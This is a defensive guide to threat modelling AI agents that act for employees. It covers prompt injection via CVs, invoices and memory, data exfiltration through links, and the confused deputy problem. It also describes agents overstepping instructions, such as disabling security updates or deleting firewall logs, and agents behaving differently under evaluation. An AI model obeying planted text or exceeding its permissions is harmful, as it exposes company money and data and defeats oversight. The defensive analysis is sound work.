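# Threat models for AI agents acting on behalf of employees

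## What changes when an employee hands work to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a file store or an accounting system, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone gave it. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can search the mailbox, look up the record and send the reply itself. To do this, it needs some of the employee's access, and most of the security questions about agents at work arise from that access.

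Handing work to AI is no longer unusual. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Twenty per cent said that AI now handles all or most of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, though they may have read those outputs carefully. The survey asked about AI in general, so the share who use agents is presumably lower. The change also looks limited so far. Gallup found in May 2026 that 14% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed it had transformed how work gets done there.

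### Four questions about harm

A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation needs to protect, who or what could harm it, how they could do so, and what the organisation does about each threat.

A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer, for example, needs to protect its money, the suppliers' bank details and the prices in its contracts. A fraudster, a dishonest clerk or a tired clerk could do harm. A common route is a forged email that asks the company to pay a supplier at a new account. Many firms stop this by requiring somebody to phone the supplier on a known number before changing the details.

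That rule works only if whoever changes the details knows it and has a reason to follow it. When the clerk passes the job to an agent, the money, the fraudster and the forged email stay the same, but the answer to the last question no longer holds, even though nobody decided to change it. This is how agents usually undermine an existing threat model.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to do threat modelling while planning to deploy an agent, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to a company's invoices may not meet that standard.

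### One request, followed through

Suppose an employee in accounts tells an AI agent to "reconcile these invoices and email the supplier". Reconciling an invoice means checking it against the order and the payment records. The request starts a chain of steps, each of which crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties or systems that the company trusts to different degrees.

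1. Employee to agent. The program that runs the agent receives the employee's words. It knows that somebody has logged in. Whether this person may ask for this particular thing is a separate matter, and the program may have no way to check it.
2. Agent to model. The program joins the request to the developer's standing instructions and to any notes saved from earlier sessions, and sends the whole text to a language model, often on another company's servers. Company data may leave the building here.
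3. Model to tool. The model cannot open a mailbox. It returns text that names a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software then runs the call. This is the last point at which the company can inspect a proposed action before it happens.
4. Tool to company system. The tool presents a credential, usually an access token, which is a digital pass with set limits and an expiry time. The finance system opens whatever records the credential covers. It has no information about why anyone wants them.
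5. Invoice to model. The contents of the invoices come back and join the same text that holds the employee's request. A supplier wrote those contents, or somebody posing as a supplier did.
6. Agent to supplier. The email goes out, perhaps from the employee's own address, with whatever the model put in it.

The middle steps repeat, so a seven-word request can produce dozens of boundary crossings, and the employee may see only the first and last. A clerk who did the same job by hand handled every crossing, reading the invoice, logging in to the finance system and writing the email, and could stop at any of them if something looked odd. Most companies never wrote that check down as a control because it was already part of how the clerk did the job.

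The fifth of the six crossings deserves the most suspicion. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into perception, reasoning, memory and action, and identifies a blind spot in perception, where trusted instructions meet untrusted outside data and an attacker can hide commands. Memory increases the danger because planted text can remain in the agent's saved notes and take effect in a later session. Extra checks at each boundary would help, but they would slow agents down, and speed is much of the reason companies want them. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* describes this tension and observes that many AI tools that connect to outside data or other tools currently trust those connections by default.

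### What insider defences take for granted

Security teams already have a discipline for dealing with harm done through legitimate access, and they call the people who hold that access insiders. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, the official US account, applies the term to "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources.

Practitioners usually sort insider threats into careless, malicious and compromised. A careless insider sends a confidential file to the wrong address or ignores a security update. A malicious insider steals or commits sabotage for gain or out of a grievance. In the compromised case, an outsider logs in with the stolen credentials of an employee who may have done nothing wrong, and the company's systems record the activity as an insider's. *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) quotes Morey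 Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust, who notes that many ransomware campaigns now begin this way.

The defences against all of them rest on beliefs about people. Sarig (2026) remarks in *The New Insider* that these beliefs were so obvious that nobody wrote them down. Sarig works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for agents and benefits if the old defences look obsolete, but the observation is good.

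One assumption is that people work at human speed, which gives a monitoring team time to catch a clerk copying the customer database. An agent runs without breaks, and one employee can run several at once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. Sarig's claim that a week's worth of mistakes now takes about a second is a vendor's exaggeration. But if the invoice agent misreads one column, it can send the same wrong figure to every supplier on the list before anyone opens the first reply.

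Another assumption is that the insider knows the rules. CISA describes negligent insiders as generally familiar with the policies they ignore, which is why training and reprimands are sensible responses to them. Huntress' *AI Agent Security Risks* points out that an agent never sat through onboarding or signed a confidentiality agreement. A company can and should write its rules into the agent's standing instructions, but the model processes them as text alongside everything else, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents may bypass such instructions to reach their objectives. It gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require a restart, whereas a human administrator would know that the instruction wasn't meant that way. The agent's lack of unwritten rules is a bigger loss than its lack of written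 ones, since a good accounts clerk grows wary when a supplier changes banks in the week of a large payment, whether or not a policy mentions it.

Investigators trace an action to the account that performed it, then to the account's owner. If an agent uses the employee's own credentials, the records show only the employee; if it has its own identity, they can show both. A sponsored article published in 2026 by ISACA, the IT auditors' association, reports that agents in many workplaces run with the same permissions as the employee, and that a lack of distinct agent identities leaves a gap in attribution. Login records were already ambiguous before agents. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity firm SailPoint, told Alger how hard it is to tell malice, honest error and a stolen account apart when the credentials are valid. Agents add at least three more possible explanations for the same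 log entry: the employee asked for exactly that action, the model misread a reasonable request, or someone outside the company steered the model.

Sarig also argues that agents undermine the assumption that insiders behave in patterns, which lets a monitoring system flag anyone who departs from them. The case for this is weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate does point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, but Sarig's own remedy is to record what each agent normally does and raise an alarm when it deviates, which assumes that agents behave in patterns too. An agent with one narrow job may well behave more regularly than the person who used to do it.

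### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The most distinctive new route to harm is prompt injection, which uses the fifth crossing. Someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without an account on the recruiter's system. An invoice could also carry hidden text, and the agent that reads it can send email.

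SQL injection is a similar and older problem, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Engineers largely solved it by sending the user's entry to the database in a slot marked as data, which the database engine will never execute. A language model has no such slot. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The employee's request, the developer's rules and the supplier's invoice are all in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism enforces a distinction between commands and content. Developers can label the invoice as data, or train the model to give less weight to orders inside it. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and suggests regarding the model as an "inherently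 confusable deputy".

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It means a program that someone tricks into using its own legitimate permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write in that directory and let the debugging output replace the billing records.

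Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. A compiler that refused every file in the directory would block legitimate requests, and one that checked for the billing file by name would need a new check whenever another sensitive file was added. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission. In Hardy's analysis, the underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, so the output can go only where the user could have put it.

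An agent is in the same position as the compiler but has one less protection. A programmer could read the compiler's code and see which file name came from the user and which was built in. In a model's input, only the wording marks that difference, and an attacker can imitate the wording. Hardy's remedy also fits agents less well, because it suits cases where the person asking can point to the exact file in advance, and people hand work to agents partly so that the agent will find the right files itself.

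Prompt injection and borrowed permission often occur together, though either can arise alone. A hidden sentence that skews a summary is prompt injection without borrowed permission. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of borrowed permission without prompt injection, in which an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the IT group openly asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, and nothing checks whether the employee does too.

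For planning, David C proposes the pessimistic assumption that a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, this means imagining a stranger with access to the company's mailbox and finance records. The exercise is useful even for readers who expect injections to be rare.

### Whether to call the agent an insider

An AI agent could be treated as an insider if it has an employee's access and can do the damage an employee could. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer extend the definition of an insider to AI by changing "person" to "entity". They would still have organisations vet insiders before granting trust and monitor them afterwards. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the same case for government in *Misaligned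 AI as a New Insider Risk*. On their reading of the official definitions, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that do damage, intentionally or not. These definitions don't require malice, so they don't exclude a machine. However, they add that most existing frameworks refer to "a person", which may leave AI models outside the programmes meant to catch this kind of harm.

That gap is still open. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) warns that organisations relying on the guide to cover agents will have a blind spot.

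The objection to calling an agent an "insider" is that the word suggests the wrong remedies. Much insider defence relies on deterrence, which requires someone with a job and a reputation to lose. Sarig, who strongly supports the label, concedes that nobody can fire or scare an agent. Background checks also have little to examine. Pistillo and colleagues would replace them with adversarial testing, which is reasonable, but a vetting officer examines how a person behaved when the stakes were real, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation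 and diverges later, so the claim doesn't show how common such agents are.

ArgoBox's *Stop Calling Agents Employees* (2026), a personal blog post, makes the complaint about responsibility most bluntly. A company can discipline an employee and hold that employee responsible, but it cannot do this to a model, so responsibility stays with whoever designed the system. The source is slight, but its point is right and, if anything, too narrow, because responsibility also lies with whoever approved the agent's permissions and whoever gave it the task. An investigation that stops at "the agent leaked the file" misses all of these people, who can still be deterred.

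People disagree partly because they mean different things by "insider threat". Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about a model that pursues goals nobody intended, though they acknowledge that such behaviour in controlled tests does not show that deployed models will do the same. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term for an agent that an attacker has taken over. DTEX, a vendor of insider-risk software, applies it to any ordinary agent that is "trusted, connected, and capable of acting", and says that agents form no grievance or intent. A company could accept DTEX's view without taking a position on whether models will pursue unintended goals.

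A working threat model should probably treat the agent as an insider when listing access and as a tool when assigning responsibility. DTEX's classification comes close to this because it describes the human and the agent as a pair. A malicious employee may work with a manipulated agent or exploit one that is functioning normally. A well-meaning employee may rely on an agent that an outsider has compromised. There are also cases where neither is malicious or compromised, but the agent had more permission than the task needed. Because each entry includes the employee, whoever fills it in has to ask who gave the instruction.

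## Listing the agents and mapping what they can reach

A threat model covers only the agents the company knows about, so the first step is to find every agent in use. Most companies should expect four kinds: products the IT department bought and approved, coding assistants developers run on their laptops, agents staff built on a platform the company already pays for, and agents somebody connected to a work account without asking anyone. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists the last kind among the common causes of trouble because nobody registers or monitors these agents.

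### Finding the agents

No single record shows all four kinds.

| Where to look | What turns up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records and vendors' admin pages | Approved products | Agent features that a vendor later adds to software the company already owns |
| Admin pages of agent-building platforms | Agents built by staff | Agents that staff built on personal accounts |
| Device inventories | Coding assistants and other programs on company laptops | Many browser extensions and scripts, and how many agents one program runs |
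| Consent records | Apps connected to company mail, calendars or files | Agents that use the employee's own login or read files on the laptop |
| Network logs | Traffic to AI providers | Agents on a vendor's servers or a personal device, and whether the traffic comes from a chatbot or an agent |
| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff bought themselves | Free and open-source tools |

Consent records are the best source for finding unapproved agents. When an employee connects an outside app to a work account, they accept a list of permissions, and the company's identity system records who accepted, when, and which permissions they granted. The records don't label apps as AI agents, so somebody still has to look up unfamiliar names.

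Device inventories give an incomplete picture of agents and their access. Huntress's guide to agent risks notes that agents often arrive through developer tools, browser extensions and automation scripts, and that one workstation can run several of them with different goals and different data. If a security tool can identify only the machine, the company can only allow all of its agents or block all of them. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) adds that an agent on a workstation inherits the trust of that machine and of every identity it can use there. An inventory that records only which laptop an agent runs on is therefore of little use until someone works out which accounts that laptop is logged in to.

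It is also worth asking staff, who will answer more honestly if the first person to own up doesn't lose the tool.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Much of the benefit comes from denying access, because an unregistered agent stops working and its owner comes forward to complain. Blocking unregistered agents has no effect on an agent that logs in as the employee.

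### OpenClaw in Microsoft accounts

In April 2026, Huntress published the results of a search of its customers' Microsoft tenants for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their mail, calendar and file storage to automate routine work. A tenant is a company's own section of Microsoft's cloud, with its staff accounts, mail and files. Huntress found dozens of OpenClaw apps in late February, and the number kept growing in March.

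Most of the apps fell into two groups. In the first, a single employee had given the agent access to their own mailbox or calendar. Microsoft calls these delegated permissions, and in theory they can't exceed the employee's own access. Huntress reports that, by default, employees can grant them without an administrator's approval. The damage an agent could do depends on which employee granted access, since a finance director's mailbox, for example, is valuable to a fraudster.

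In the other group, somebody had registered the agent centrally and given it broad permissions across the whole tenant. Huntress could not distinguish some of these permission sets from those of high-value administrator tools. They included permission to change the staff directory, register or delete other applications, control every site in SharePoint (Microsoft's file-sharing system), and change how users prove who they are. Some apps could also grant further permissions, which would let them expand their own access. Anyone who stole such an app's secret keys would get all of its permissions.

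Permissions that cover a whole tenant without a signed-in user require an administrator's consent, so in the worst cases somebody with authority approved far more than the job needed. The guide to agent risks mentions these administrator-level powers almost in the same breath as the single click an employee needs to approve an app, which can suggest that one click opened up the whole company. The original account describes the two separately. Huntress advises companies to stop employees from approving apps themselves. That would deal with the one-click assistants, but the administrators who approved too much would still decide on tenant-wide access.

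Huntress doesn't say how many tenants it searched, so readers can't convert "dozens" into a rate. It searched for apps by name, so it would have missed an agent that someone had called "Finance helper". It also sells an inventory tool for this purpose. It reports no case of an attacker using one of these apps. These limits cast little doubt on the permissions themselves, which an administrator can check in an afternoon.

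A company repeating the exercise should sort apps by what they can do before looking at their names. In Microsoft's system, it should look closely at any permission ending in "ReadWrite.All", particularly one that covers the directory, applications or app roles. It should then check who consented, whether the permissions have changed since, and which mailboxes and files the app has accessed.

### What to record for each agent

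Each agent then needs a registry entry. Seven fields are enough to start, and the invoice agent from the previous section serves as an example of how to fill them in.

- **Owner.** A named person who answers for the agent, such as the head of accounts. "The finance team" won't do, because teams don't pick up the phone.
- **Purpose.** A sentence specific enough to rule things out. "Matches supplier invoices to orders and queries differences by email" does this, whereas "supports finance" would permit almost anything.
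- **Credentials.** The accounts and access tokens the agent uses, when they expire, and whether they belong to the agent or to an employee.
- **Readable data.** Everything the credentials open, even if the agent normally reads a small part of it. The invoice agent may need one folder and have the whole mailbox.
- **Possible actions.** Every record it can change and every message it can send, with a mark against anything that nobody can undo.
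- **Sources of outside text.** Supplier emails, attached invoices, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations all count, since someone outside the company can write in them.
- **Installed tools.** This includes tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent functions to call, and skills or plugins, which are packages of instructions or code that extend it. Record the versions too, as malicious skills for OpenClaw are already in circulation.

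The Coalition for Secure AI would add technical details such as the model version and a fingerprint of the agent's code, so investigators can connect an action to the exact state of the agent that took it. A company that buys its agents may struggle to get the fingerprint, but it can usually ask for the model version.

Entries go out of date quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at launch. Other agents gradually came to rely on its output. An attacker then compromised a minor tool in its workflow and gained the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments, without setting off any alerts. A yearly review could easily miss a change like this, so the owner should update the entry whenever the agent gains a tool or permission, or another agent starts to depend on it.

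### Drawing the data flow

A diagram, even one on a whiteboard, can show how a stranger's text could lead an agent to move the company's money. The registry doesn't show this because it only lists what each agent can reach.

1. Draw a box for each person, program, data store and outside party involved.
2. Draw an arrow wherever text, data or a request passes between them, and write on it the credential that the sender uses.
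3. Mark the trust boundaries, such as the six crossings in the invoice example.
4. Highlight every arrow that could carry text written by somebody outside the company.
5. Follow each highlighted arrow forward until it reaches an action or leaves the company.

The diagram needs a separate box for the agent's saved notes, with an arrow back to the model, to show that text can affect the agent days after it arrives. It also needs boxes for other agents that use this agent's output.

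*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines the trusted core as the components whose compromise would undermine everything else: the model and its standing instructions, the software that runs the tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the index of company documents. Whatever users type, outsiders write or tools return lies outside the core. The model's output needs checking too, because the survey treats the model as an untrusted generator of code. People drawing these diagrams tend to treat everything inside the company as safe, but under this definition the employee's own request crosses a trust boundary like any other input. That is the right assumption for a company that also worries about insiders.

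Dehghantanha then labels each arrow with the technique an attacker would use and the conditions it requires. For the invoice agent, one path runs from a forged supplier email to a changed bank account and then to a payment. It works only if the model acts on instructions in the email and the agent's credential allows it to edit supplier records. The company can't guarantee that the model will ignore the email, but it can block this path by removing the permission to edit supplier records. The Coalition for Secure AI lists almost the same failure among its examples, but in its version the agent also runs under a shared technical account, which obscures who did what.

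### Two quick ways to sort agents

A company with forty agents won't carefully diagram every one, so it needs to decide which to examine first. Two simple rules can help.

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts agents on a grid by capability and impact. Capability ranges from answering simple questions to planning and carrying out several steps that change things. Impact ranges from public data to personal records, financial systems and the controls of the company's infrastructure.

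| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Answers public questions. Needs registration, basic logging and a narrow account | Reads sensitive data. Needs credentials issued for one task, strict limits on data, and checks on the environment it runs in |
| **High capability** | Automates unimportant internal work. Needs short-lived access tokens and alerts for unusual access | Handles money, administration or personal data. Needs the full set of controls, including human approval |

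Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the other rule, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", in 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. An attacker who plants text in the untrusted content may then be able to make the agent collect the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

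The rules give the same result for some agents and different results for others, as three examples show. The invoice agent reads supplier email and finance records and sends email. A mail summariser reads one employee's mailbox and opens the links in it, but can't send messages or change anything. The patch agent, based on the Australian Signals Directorate's example from the previous section, installs updates and deletes files on company devices. In this version, it takes text only from staff and can't send anything outside the company.

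| Agent | Place on the grid | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | High capability, high impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail summariser | Low capability, high impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch agent | High capability, high impact | Yes | No | No |

Both rules rank the invoice agent highest, but they differ on the mail summariser, which the grid classes as less capable because it only reads. The summariser can still leak data by opening a link, because the web address it requests can contain text from the mailbox, and whoever runs the website can see that address. The grid's controls for this cell would limit how much the agent could leak but wouldn't stop the leak, and they don't include human approval. A careful assessor might notice the links and move the agent up a level, but nothing in the grid prompts anyone to ask where an agent's text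 comes from.

Willison's trifecta rule makes the opposite error with the patch agent. The agent lacks two of the three elements, so the rule doesn't flag it, yet it deleted the firewall logs when a malicious employee asked it to. An agent that passes the rule may still be dangerous, because the rule covers only data theft through planted text and not sabotage, honest mistakes or an employee with a grudge.

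It makes sense to apply both and use the stricter answer. Checking for the trifecta takes about a minute because three registry fields already contain the necessary information. The check is worth repeating whenever someone installs a tool, since adding web access to an agent that reads mail can complete the trifecta.

### Checklists for naming the threats

The remaining task is to name what could go wrong along each path. Several organisations publish checklists for this, with different starting points.

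STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, starts from the diagram. Its initials stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record proves), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The assessor checks whether each of the six could happen at each box and arrow. For example, a forged invoice on the arrow from supplier to agent is spoofing. The method is quick to learn and mostly works as well on agents as on ordinary software. It has trouble with an agent that misreads a figure and emails it to a supplier, because the error somewhat resembles tampering but involves no attacker.

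The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, published MAESTRO in 2025 to fill gaps of this kind. Its users divide an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents, and look for threats within and between them. This suits a company that builds agents, but one that rents them can't see most of the lower layers and would spend a lot of time guessing.

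OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten lists of software risks. It published a list for agents in December 2025. According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the ten entries are:

- hijacking of the agent's goal;
- misuse of tools;
- abuse of identity and privilege;
- supply-chain weaknesses;
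- unexpected running of code;
- poisoning of memory and context;
- insecure messages between agents;
- cascading failures;
- exploitation of people's trust in agents;
- rogue agents.

OWASP's list of ten AI agent risks is the best fit for agents acting on behalf of employees. It also covers some accidents, since its definition of tool misuse, reproduced in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, includes ambiguous prompts as a cause. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the risks are not theoretical, but their announcement names an incident for only six of the ten. It names none for identity abuse, insecure messages, cascading failures or misplaced trust.

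OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models, revised in August 2026, covers chatbots as well as agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, meaning a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place, and checking for it would have identified the OpenClaw apps with tenant-wide powers.

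For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried it or victims never noticed. Misinformation ranks seventh, although it is among the most common risks in the incident data. A company should use the list to identify risks, then rank them for itself.

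ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the US research non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, so it is useful for tracing an attack from beginning to end. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) used it to map reported OpenClaw incidents and match them to mitigations. Three months later the Australian Signals Directorate warned that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focused on weaknesses in the models and might miss attacks unique to agents. The Directorate recommends OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling in the same guidance, so the warning is best read as advice not to rely on them alone.

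On 9 November, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, released a draft attack taxonomy that concentrates on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This should help people use the same words for the same attack, but because the scheme is built around attackers, it has no obvious place for harm caused by a well-meaning employee. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so a company that adopts the categories now may have to change them.

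The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance groups risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Its coverage of accountability is unusual and useful, but five broad headings are less helpful than a detailed list to someone working from a diagram. The guidance also argues that examining components one by one isn't enough, because failures often come from how they interact. It suggests System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method that begins with the losses an organisation can't accept and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The method takes longer than a checklist, but it can identify failures that involve no attacker and no faulty component.

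Deliberate misuse by an employee is where the checklists help least.

| Checklist | Where a malicious employee fits |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | Under repudiation or elevation of privilege, but an employee who misuses access they are allowed to have can slip through |
| MAESTRO | Nowhere in particular, since the layers describe technology |
| OWASP list for agents | Under identity and privilege abuse, if the agent has more access than the employee |
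| OWASP list for language models | Under prompt injection if the employee tricks the model, and excessive agency if the agent can do too much |
| MITRE ATLAS | Partway along the attack, because an insider doesn't need to break in |
| NIST draft | As an attacker with unusual knowledge and access |
| Australian Signals Directorate | In a worked example, the request to delete firewall logs |

The word "insider" can mislead. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls rogue agents "autonomous insider threats", so a company could address that entry and believe it had covered threats from its staff. Academic work has a similar gap. Dehghantanha lists insiders among five classes of attacker but mostly considers unintentional weaknesses.

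For a company whose employees use agents that it didn't build, STRIDE and the OWASP list for agents are probably enough to start with. The company can use STRIDE to work through the diagram and the OWASP list to find threats that nobody could have had in mind when STRIDE was written. The company itself will have to add the threat of a malicious employee. A good way to do this is to go back to the registry and ask what the people who can instruct each agent could do through it that they could not do, or would not get away with, on their own.

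## Deciding whose authority the agent acts under

An employee's ability to misuse an agent without consequences depends largely on whose permissions the agent uses. Companies often make this choice without deliberating, when someone in a hurry gives the agent whichever password or key makes it work. The choice affects what investigators can find in the logs and how much a thief could take. It also determines whether the company can shut off the agent without locking out a person.

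### Four ways to give an agent access

An agent can log in as the employee or share a technical account with other software. It can also have its own identity and rights, or act for the employee with a token that identifies them both.

| Access | What the logs show | What a thief gains | How the company withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's own login | The employee, whoever acted | Everything the employee can reach | Reset the login and end its sessions, which also interrupts the employee |
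| Shared service account | The account, but not which program or person used it | Everything that any program on the account needs, often with no expiry date | Change the key, which breaks every other program that uses it |
| Separate agent identity | The agent, but not who gave it the task | The agent's rights, covering everyone it serves | Disable the agent |
| Delegation | The employee and the agent | The permissions in one token, until it expires | Disable the agent, or stop it acting for that employee |

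Engineers call it impersonation when an agent logs in as the employee. It takes a minute to set up, but the logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's. If a supplier complains about an email from Dana in accounts, and Dana denies sending it, the company can't use the logs to check whether she did. Dana could therefore blame the agent for an email she sent, or be unable to clear herself of one she didn't.

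A service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, looks tidier but may give an agent more power than it should have. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement agent whose developers, short of time, reuse a service account with broad purchasing powers. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and contracts that it renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Investigators have to reconstruct these events from a mixture of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. This hypothetical failure requires no attacker or unusual mistake. The account had received its powers for another purpose, and nobody reconsidered them when the agent took it over.

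A separate identity suits jobs that run with nobody present, such as a nightly reconciliation, but it gives the agent the same rights no matter who instructs it. A junior clerk who can message the agent can use it to open records the clerk isn't allowed to open, which is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

Delegation keeps the agent's own identity and adds the employee's, so the finance system can check the rights of both. It takes more work to set up because the company's identity system has to issue tokens that identify both, and each application has to understand them. An old finance package may accept only a username and password.

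Where the systems permit it, a company should use delegation for work that an employee requests, and a separate identity with narrow rights for scheduled work. Shared accounts have few advantages besides speed. Few people in the field dispute that agents need their own identities. The Coalition for Secure AI treats agents as distinct identities, and the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of responses to a NIST enquiry about securing agents lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among the firms that want unique credentials, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. This advice is sound, although some of these firms sell identity products and would profit from it.

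### The shortcuts NIST warns against

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes how companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades. It draws on public comments and conversations with industry, but gives no figures for how common each mistake is.

Shared credentials come first, for the reasons Dana's case shows. According to the post, they do the most damage where a firm must be able to prove who did something, as with payments and health records.

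Long-lived API keys are another problem because a key is in effect a password for software and doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone who finds the key can call the service. People leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where an agent that can read the files may find them. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits could use an abandoned credential to gain more access.

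Broad permissions were a minor problem when only people had them, because most employees never try most of what their accounts permit. But an agent given a vague instruction may quickly try several ways to reach its goal, and some of them may involve deleting a dataset.

The post also criticises the common practice of running an agent on a laptop under the employee's own account, because the agent then impersonates the employee and has broad access. The practice also makes a central registry harder to maintain and encourages people to store keys in local files. Since developers will keep working locally, NIST suggests confining the agent to a sandbox, where it can run code and commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

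Even a well-designed arrangement can revert to impersonation. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets software ask the user for more information during a task. This is useful for asking Dana which supplier she meant, but the software could also use it to ask for her password. The protocol warns developers against using elicitation for sensitive information. NIST also cautions that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

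One reader commented under the post that people took each shortcut because nothing else would get the agent running as quickly, and that more guidance won't change that. This seems right. If getting a proper agent identity takes three weeks and a form, employees will give the agent their own passwords instead. A company that wants delegation should make it the quickest option, with a ready-made registration page and sensible default permissions. On 27 October, NIST published the next post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which moves from these mistakes to the design of identity systems.

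### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access your account. RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, extends OAuth so that a program can exchange one token for another. It predates today's agents, but its distinction between impersonation and delegation fits them well. A program that impersonates an employee is indistinguishable from her to the system it uses, whereas a program with delegated authority keeps its own identity and acts as her representative.

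Suppose Dana asks the invoice agent to reconcile Monday's invoices.

1. Dana signs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, provides one that identifies Dana. This is the subject token.
2. The software that runs the agent proves the agent's identity, for example with a cryptographic key that the company issued to this agent alone, and receives an actor token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the server and requests a new one. It specifies the system it wants to use, called the audience, and what it wants to do there, called the scope.
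4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current and that company policy lets this agent act for Dana. It then works out how much of the requested scope to grant.
5. The server issues a short-lived token that identifies both Dana and the agent.
6. The software presents the new token to the finance system, which checks the signature, audience, scope and expiry before it opens a record, and logs both names.

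Without its signature and a few technical fields, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "invoices:read orders:read",
  "exp": 1796638500
}
```

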